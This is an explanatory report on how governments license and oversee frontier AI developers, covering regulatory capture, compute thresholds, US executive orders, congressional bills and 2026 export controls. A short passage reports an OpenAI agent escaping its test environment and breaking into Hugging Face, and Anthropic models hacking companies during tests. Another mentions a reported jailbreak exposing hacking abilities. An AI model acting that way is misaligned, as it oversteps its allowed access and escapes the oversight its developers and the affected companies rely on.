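# Government and industry cooperation in regulating frontier AI: licensing, delegated oversight and regulatory capture

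## The parts of a permission system for frontier AI

Under a permission system for frontier AI, a government lets companies build or release the most capable AI models on condition that they stay within certain limits. The limits may come from a statute, an executive order or a promise that the companies wrote themselves. Depending on the system, an authority may be able to stop a company or do little more than object.

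A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds today's most capable ones. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute and suggested that regulators start with the models that take the most computing power to train. Such a rule uses a compute threshold,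 which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training above which the rule applies.

Only a handful of companies can build a frontier model, because training one takes huge clusters of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and data, and skilled engineers. Copying one costs far less. Anderljung and colleagues recount how users put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model) on public websites within a week of its announcement in February 2023. A month later, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work suggested that such imitations fall short of the original. A government can therefore oversee nearly all frontier models by dealing with a few companies, but only while those companies keep their weights secure.

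### Why governments work through the companies

The firms hold much of the knowledge that a regulator would need. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for expertise where it exists. The dominant technology companies that supply it have a stake in the outcome. *Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, lists staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among its authors, alongside academics and think-tank researchers.

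Companies can try out a testing procedure in weeks, while a legislature may need years to require one. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to build some of the machinery that formal rules would later need, but they thought it would probably not be enough on its own.

Governments also want their own companies to win. Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in Route Fifty, *Trump signs AI executive order*, 2025). Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 makes it national policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on AI innovation and security, and to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). A government with that aim has reason to avoid rules that would drive its leading developers abroad or slow them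 relative to foreign rivals.

These motives lead to an exchange. The company gets permission to operate, and perhaps government contracts or help in guarding its models against foreign spies. It may also get legal certainty, for instance through a safe harbour, which legally protects a company that meets an approved standard. A policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that companies wanted assurance "that regulations don't just fluctuate every second". The state can limit what the company does, and it gets information about what the company is building and access to its models, sometimes before their public release. Either side can come to rely on the exchange so heavily that it hesitates to hold the other to the terms.

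### Five questions to ask of any system

A permission requirement can apply to a company, a model or a use. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or their uses. A requirement that applies only at release misses a model that is stolen during development or that the company uses only internally. For that reason, Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for development as well as deployment.

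The limit a developer must meet might be a procedure, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, or a result, such as preventing intruders from obtaining model weights. A compute threshold is usually not a limit, though it often looks like one, because it determines which models the rules cover but not what their developers must do.

A company can check its own safety controls or hire an external auditor to examine them and report on them. A government unit can also run tests, as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does. Whoever does the checking needs access to the company. Anderljung and colleagues list powers to demand information, inspect sites and order audits, together with protection for employees who report problems.

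The mildest sanction is publicity, and stronger ones are fines, exclusion from the market and withdrawal of a licence. Regulators can also penalise individuals. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of publicly traded companies. A voluntary scheme has no legal penalties, so it relies on embarrassment or on the government withholding something, such as a contract.

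The checker also needs oversight. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to keep it happy, and an official who hopes to work there later has a reason to be lenient. Courts, legislators, journalists and rival experts can all provide that oversight if they can see the checker's findings.

### The forms in order of strictness

The usual forms run from a bare promise to outright public control.

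| Form | What it means | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company promises to follow a rule, and no authority can punish it for breaking the promise. | A soft-drinks maker's pledge not to advertise to children |
| Registration | The company must tell an authority who it is and what it does, and may then go ahead. | The entry of a new firm in a public companies register |
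| Certification | A recognised body tests a product or company against a standard and vouches for it. | The safety mark on an electric kettle |
| Licence | The law requires permission before the activity may begin or continue, and the authority can refuse, limit or withdraw it. | A banking licence |
| Regulated monopoly | The state lets one company serve a market alone and in return controls its prices and duties. | A local electricity network |
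| State ownership | The state owns the enterprise and answers for what it does. | A national post office |

Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for the riskiest AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder methods look inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

The order describes legal form, but practice can differ. An authority that never refuses a licence constrains companies less than a certificate that every large customer demands. Companies may also need government consent in practice even when no law requires it, which is known as de facto licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is formally a voluntary commitment.

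### Delegated oversight and regulatory capture

In delegated oversight, the government lets private bodies set rules or check compliance, and supervises those bodies. The private body may be a private regulator, a non-government organisation that the government licenses to set standards for companies and check that they comply. It may also be a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds and which enforces rules on its members under a government agency. If the government stops supervising, the arrangement becomes self-regulation.

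Part of the case for delegation is distrust of a single central regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, health-care businesses and media companies, all of whom could try to sway such a regulator. It also holds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Delegation does not remove the risk of outside influence, however. Wei and colleagues count private regulators among the intermediaries through which an industry can influence policy.

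The standard worry about close cooperation is regulatory capture. Critics often apply the term to any rule a company likes, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as an industry, through its own intent and action, turning regulation consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards its own, either in the text of a law or in how officials apply it. To prove capture, an investigator must give an account of the public interest that others could refute, demonstrate that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because almost every regulation benefits somebody.

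Carpenter and Moss use a letter from 1892 to illustrate the difference between suspecting capture and proving it. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter is one interested observer's prediction, and that the commission's actual conduct needs separate evidence.

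Suppose an AI company asks a regulator to drop a safety test. If the regulator listens and refuses, the company has only lobbied. If the regulator examines the results independently, finds that the test detects no real danger and drops it, the two have honestly agreed, even though the company saves money. If the company repeatedly wins concessions by hiding cases in which the test caught something, and those concessions leave the public less safe, it has captured the regulator. The public announcement may look the same in the last two cases, so it matters a great deal where the regulator gets its evidence.

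Scholars disagree about whether capture requires intent. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. They include "cultural capture", in which officials and companies come to share assumptions, friendships or a sense of status. Such influence can work without anyone planning it, and Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture in that case.

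The public interest is just as hard to define. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and regulation, suggests measuring it by the intent of the statutes Congress has passed. That works less well for an executive order or a voluntary promise, where there may be no relevant statute. Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals for AI regulation across 17 interviews with experts.

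Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the rules were abolished, or if both the rules and the agency were replaced. Weak capture therefore calls for repairing regulation rather than abolishing it. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, whereas *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026) urges policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

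### The first American attempts, 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House, which published them as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test models internally and externally before release, share information on risks, protect unreleased weights and help outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

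The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. For the September signatories, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, which brought in companies behind the frontier. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

No one had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

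These figures measure what companies disclosed, so they may understate what companies did. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft, and apart from the promise on public reporting, they never agreed to publish proof. Some of the zeros also went to companies that largely do not develop models. The study still shows a flaw in the design, because two years on, the public could not tell whether many of the promises had changed anything.

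Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, added a legal duty. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies that were developing powerful "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to, to keep the government informed about:

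- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had very fast internal connections and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

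Of the categories in the table above, this was closest to registration. The company had to report, but section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to forbid a training run or block a release. It also set no level of danger at which a developer had to stop, and the government would learn of test results largely from the companies that ran the tests.

The duty rested on a presidential order, so the next president could end it by signing another. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden measures (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments survived, though still without anyone to monitor them. Executive Order 14409 later included some tasks similar to those in the Biden order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced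 Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary and short of formal licensing.

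## Licences written into law

A licensing requirement created by statute, unlike the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, lets an authority refuse permission, and only Congress can repeal it.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. In September the subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework that called for licensing the most advanced models (Smith, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, 2024). *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an American regime, also cites Senate evidence from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, in support of licensing.

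*Certified Safe* calls such a regime approval regulation. A firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. American drug law works this way, and Congress built it up after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine for strep throat containing a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The maker had checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Congress then required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended the period to 180 days and began requiring clinical trials for both safety and effectiveness.

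### The stages of a licence

An AI licence can cover the computers, the training run or the release of the model. Smith would set requirements for all three, through one licence or several. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need approval for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for permission to train a model in one of them and again before offering the finished model to customers.

At the hardware stage, the data centre's owner applies for the licence. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a licence for any cloud provider or data centre operating above 10^17 operations per second. The owner would have to track its chips and verify its customers' identities, and the regulator would decide whether it may operate. This limit is low. Roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, can reach it in theory, and a cluster running at exactly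 that rate would need about three years to perform the 10^25 operations at which ControlAI's training licence begins. A low limit makes it harder for a developer to hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites, but it also means licensing many data centres that will never train a frontier model. It also does nothing about sites abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule that month to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. An American developer that wanted to avoid a licence could also try renting chips overseas.

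Under the *Certified Safe* scheme, a developer would apply for a Training Authorization before training starts. The application would describe the model, give a timetable and estimate how the model's capabilities will progress, and the regulator would verify the safety and security measures it has agreed with the developer. ControlAI would ask for a risk management plan that includes shutdown procedures. Requiring authorization this early guards against theft during training, but the regulator has to judge a forecast. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, so even an honest estimate can be wrong, and *Certified Safe* therefore suggests estimating capabilities again at checkpoints during training.

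*Certified Safe* has the regulator and the developer write the terms of a model's final examination while the model trains, a step based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment in a Certification Basis, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one. No one yet has a complete list of requirements that would show a frontier model is ready, or a reliable experiment for each requirement.

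The regulator also has to decide how specific its requirements should be. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare a broad principle, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with a rule that prescribes a particular testing protocol. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules over time. Their recommendation rests partly on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. A licensing authority that starts this way will have wide discretion, which will give developers it turns down many grounds for challenging its decisions in court.

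After training, the developer runs the agreed experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the legal conditions of use and how to keep the model safe. Smith warned in 2024 that the science of evaluation was at an early stage and that even leading developers discovered new capabilities after release. A company that keeps its model in-house avoids the examination. ControlAI would add an application licence for businesses that build products on a licensed model. They would have to declare the product's purpose and sector, and the regulator would automatically approve anything substantially similar to an earlier application. Without automatic approval, a regulator would probably receive more applications than it could handle.

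Approval brings continuing duties. Smith suggests that developers monitor a model's inputs and outputs and report new dangers. Anderljung and colleagues would repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerged. Under ControlAI's plan, an expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Withdrawing a licence works as long as the developer runs the model on its own servers. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone may hold a copy and the regulator cannot recall them, so permission to publish is effectively permanent, even if it formally expires. Even when the model runs on the developer's servers, the regulator may hesitate to cut off hospitals and banks that depend on it.

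Smith sees no obvious choice of federal agency for this work. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls, the Energy Department has supercomputers and guards nuclear secrets, and a new agency could specialise. Smith thinks speed may be the most important attribute. ControlAI prefers an independent commission modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission, with members from both parties and possibly funded by fees on the companies it regulates. Any of these bodies would have to compete with industry for the same specialists.

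### Where to draw the line

Many proposals use training compute to decide who needs a licence, largely because a developer can calculate it before training begins. For a standard language model the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 operations per token, and training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above ControlAI's limit of 10^25, so the developer would need a licence.

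Now suppose algorithms improve threefold in a year. The same capability then takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the limit, so the next developer can build an equally dangerous model without a licence. To keep such models covered, the regulator would have to cut the limit to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two, and each cut would require smaller developers to get licences.

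The largest training runs, meanwhile, are using more compute. *Certified Safe* puts the growth in training compute at more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate, a developer that starts at 1.2 × 10^25 operations passes 10^26 in about eighteen months. A fixed limit will therefore continue to cover new models from the leading companies, while older capabilities become achievable with too little compute to reach it. Covering the newest models may be enough if the concern is what an untried model might turn out to do. But the limit will not guard against a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, once someone can build that ability with less compute than the limit.

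Training compute has also become a poorer guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and such models perform better when they use more computation on each question. o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less than the limit of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. A law would also have to settle whether to include the computation that generates synthetic training data, and whether a run that fails and restarts from a checkpoint counts twice, and a company near the limit would favour the answers that kept it below.

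A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a House bill, would have officials set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation. Such a threshold targets the danger directly and does not weaken as algorithms improve. But a model cannot be tested before it exists, so a capability threshold cannot determine who needs permission to start training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also see a perverse incentive for developers not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under the law.

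They would regulate the company instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can track spending more easily than technical change, the list of covered companies changes slowly, and start-ups are not covered. Company-wide rules can also address risks that testing a single model would not reveal, such as careless handling of an algorithmic secret, poor vetting of staff, or many small models working together. They cite banking as one precedent because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill usually doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

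A spending trigger could also miss a company that matches the frontier for less than $1 billion, which becomes easier as algorithms improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan specify which companies to regulate but take no position on how strict the duties should be, so their proposal leaves open whether those companies need permission for anything.

### Objections to approval

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA and co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, examined the comparison with medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), written with Carson Ezell. They found that it fits poorly in several respects. AI products are hard to define, their harms are deeply uncertain, and many actors share the work of developing and using them.

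A developer can change an AI model after approval by training it further, giving it new tools or letting it compute for longer, whereas a medicine has a fixed composition and dose. *Certified Safe* responds that the development of frontier models follows a standard sequence that suits approval in stages. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because so much capability now comes from later training and the software around a model. A law would at least need to define which changes require new approval.

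Uncertainty about harms gives reasons both for and against licensing. A drug trial can look for injuries in patients, but no one can list everything that a more capable model might do, so a pass would give the public less information than an FDA approval does. However, having to prove a model's safety forces the developer to share what it knows.

Events in July 2026 support the case for checks before release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The agent used two OpenAI models, one an internal prototype. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A licence that applied only at release would not have covered how OpenAI tested its prototype.

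Licensing could also protect the companies that already lead. Smith warns that sprawling and complex rules could entrench a handful of them, and Altman's early support for licensing makes the warning somewhat more credible. The usual reply is that newcomers already can't afford frontier training, so a high threshold excludes nobody who could otherwise compete. This is true only while training at the threshold is too expensive for smaller firms. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more of them, and the regulator must either burden them or raise the threshold above models it considered dangerous a few years earlier.

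Neither work recommends imposing full approval immediately. Carpenter and Ezell want to learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods. The urgent recommendations in *Certified Safe* are to improve evaluations, begin specifying what makes a model ready for deployment, and improve tracking of how computing power is used.

### China's filing system

China has required permission for some generative AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review these filings, and in practice companies wait for the regulator to list their service before opening it to the public. Baidu's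 Ernie Bot was among the first to open, at the end of August 2023. Under separate rules on algorithm filing, officials have 30 working days to act on a complete application, though the whole process can take longer.

By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services, or about 19 a month, so a state can evidently screen services at that rate. The Chinese system has a different purpose from the American proposals. Its rules give great weight to political content, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values", alongside discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company needs no permission under these measures to train a frontier model or use one internally. The system also favours providers that can work with Chinese regulators and censorship rules. ChatGPT is not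 on the list, and OpenAI does not offer it in mainland China.

### The bills before Congress

Blumenthal and Hawley later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deploying them. The department would judge how likely various "adverse scenarios" were. According to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, the department could nationalise the technology if it considered those scenarios likely enough.

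The main House proposal was milder at first. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and have licensed independent auditors check every six months that they were following them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have written CAISI into law, given it $300 million over three years and, for the same three years, barred states from regulating how companies build models.

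Consumer groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO immediately criticised that restriction on the states. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, among them the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft's sponsors split it up, and eleven bills carrying most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Saxena (2026) wrote *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

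The safety provisions became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It combines a compute threshold with company-based regulation. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys the model, and notify the Commerce Department of serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months, must also follow a published plan for catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also retain a private verifier.

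One clause resembles a licence but is really a registration requirement. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without paying a fee and filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every year. The statement covers only names, addresses, ownership and contacts, and the clause sets no safety test. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is little to a company that has spent $1 billion. The bill does require true licences for the private verifiers.

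The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas a licence applicant has to show that its product is safe. No other federal authority could restrict a model on the same grounds. If the Act had been in force, that might have complicated the 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, depending on the reasons the government gave.

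Two definitions weaken the scheme. The verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite considerable danger. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Commerce Department could raise the coverage thresholds but never lower them. Yet the department must take improvements in algorithms into account when it sets the thresholds. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, a model as capable as one trained today with 10^26 operations would need only about 3.3 × 10^25 and would fall outside the Act.

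The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, deals mainly with shutdown. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. These companies would need the technical means to stop the system and cut off its users. After a serious incident, such as a loss of control or an unintended action that killed at least ten people, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it $20 million a day.

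This bill would not cover a company that kept its most advanced model for internal use, because it applies only to technology offered to third parties. Its definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply. The government could have answered that the agent had left the controlled environment in which red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place.

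In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed and would ban superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The pause would apply above 10^25 operations, and violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

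In the November elections Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

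As of 4 December, lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final law or whether it should override state rules, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump, who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, can veto any bill they pass. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

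## Government control of model releases in the United States in 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, so no American statute required a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Even so, within four weeks in June and July, Anthropic shut off two models because of a government order, and OpenAI held back the general release of another model at officials' request.

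### Claude Mythos and the drafting of the order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a version of its Claude model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Both defenders and attackers can use such a model, and CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, listed banks, governments and hospitals among those whose systems Mythos could expose. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of trusted organisations.

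The White House had until then opposed almost any AI regulation, but by early May its officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for reviewing new models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The White House's cyber office was separately drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The Commerce Department also announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so five leading developers had agreed to government testing before the president signed anything.

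Officials argued for weeks over how strict the new programme should be and whether to make it mandatory. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. The final order gives it up to 30 days, which the law firm A&O Shearman calls the most significant change in the text.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review process.

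The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials must also set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

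Publishing the hacking test would show adversaries what American agencies look for and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. But because the test is secret, a developer cannot work out beforehand whether its model is covered, which it could do with a compute threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that officials have to share results with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for replying, and that a developer would find it hard to contest a designation based on a classified record. The test also measures only hacking, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

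The order also sets out voluntary steps for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. It can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, the organisations that may use the model before its general release. These are meant to include hospitals, banks and utilities, which could use a powerful model to find and fix their security weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

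The 30 days in the order come before release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The government gets the model first, then the partners, then the public. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than 30 days to release it publicly.

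Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Departments can still use their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also says that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company that believed officials had turned the voluntary review into a licence could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

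The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to join a voluntary scheme. Those that join can expect closer help with security, but also more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. Officials would hold sensitive details from several companies, which would make federal computers a more attractive target for hackers.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

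Anthropic introduced two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, a week after the order and long before the review process existed. It received a government directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

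*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reporting that another American company had alerted senior officials to its concern that researchers had found a way to access the models' unrestricted hacking abilities. These included finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

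The directive was an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that one company needs an export licence for a particular activity. Most export controls are public rules that list the products and destinations they cover, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also allows these individual notices. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to stop American firms supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The government does not publish the letters. They concern one company's dealings, and publication would presumably warn the foreign customer, although public restrictions often follow.

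Letters of this kind usually name a few buyers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff in the United States. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so an export rule could cover those employees.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice. Quartz (2026) reported that it had roughly 90 minutes, while the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper that summarised Anthropic's later account, reported that the directive took effect immediately. The company would have had to sort its users by citizenship that evening, and missing any foreigner would have put it in breach. It switched both models off for everyone, which the government had not ordered. The letter did not restrict American citizens.

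Mayer Brown describes the legal basis as novel in several ways. The letter cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might be diverted to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered only model weights.

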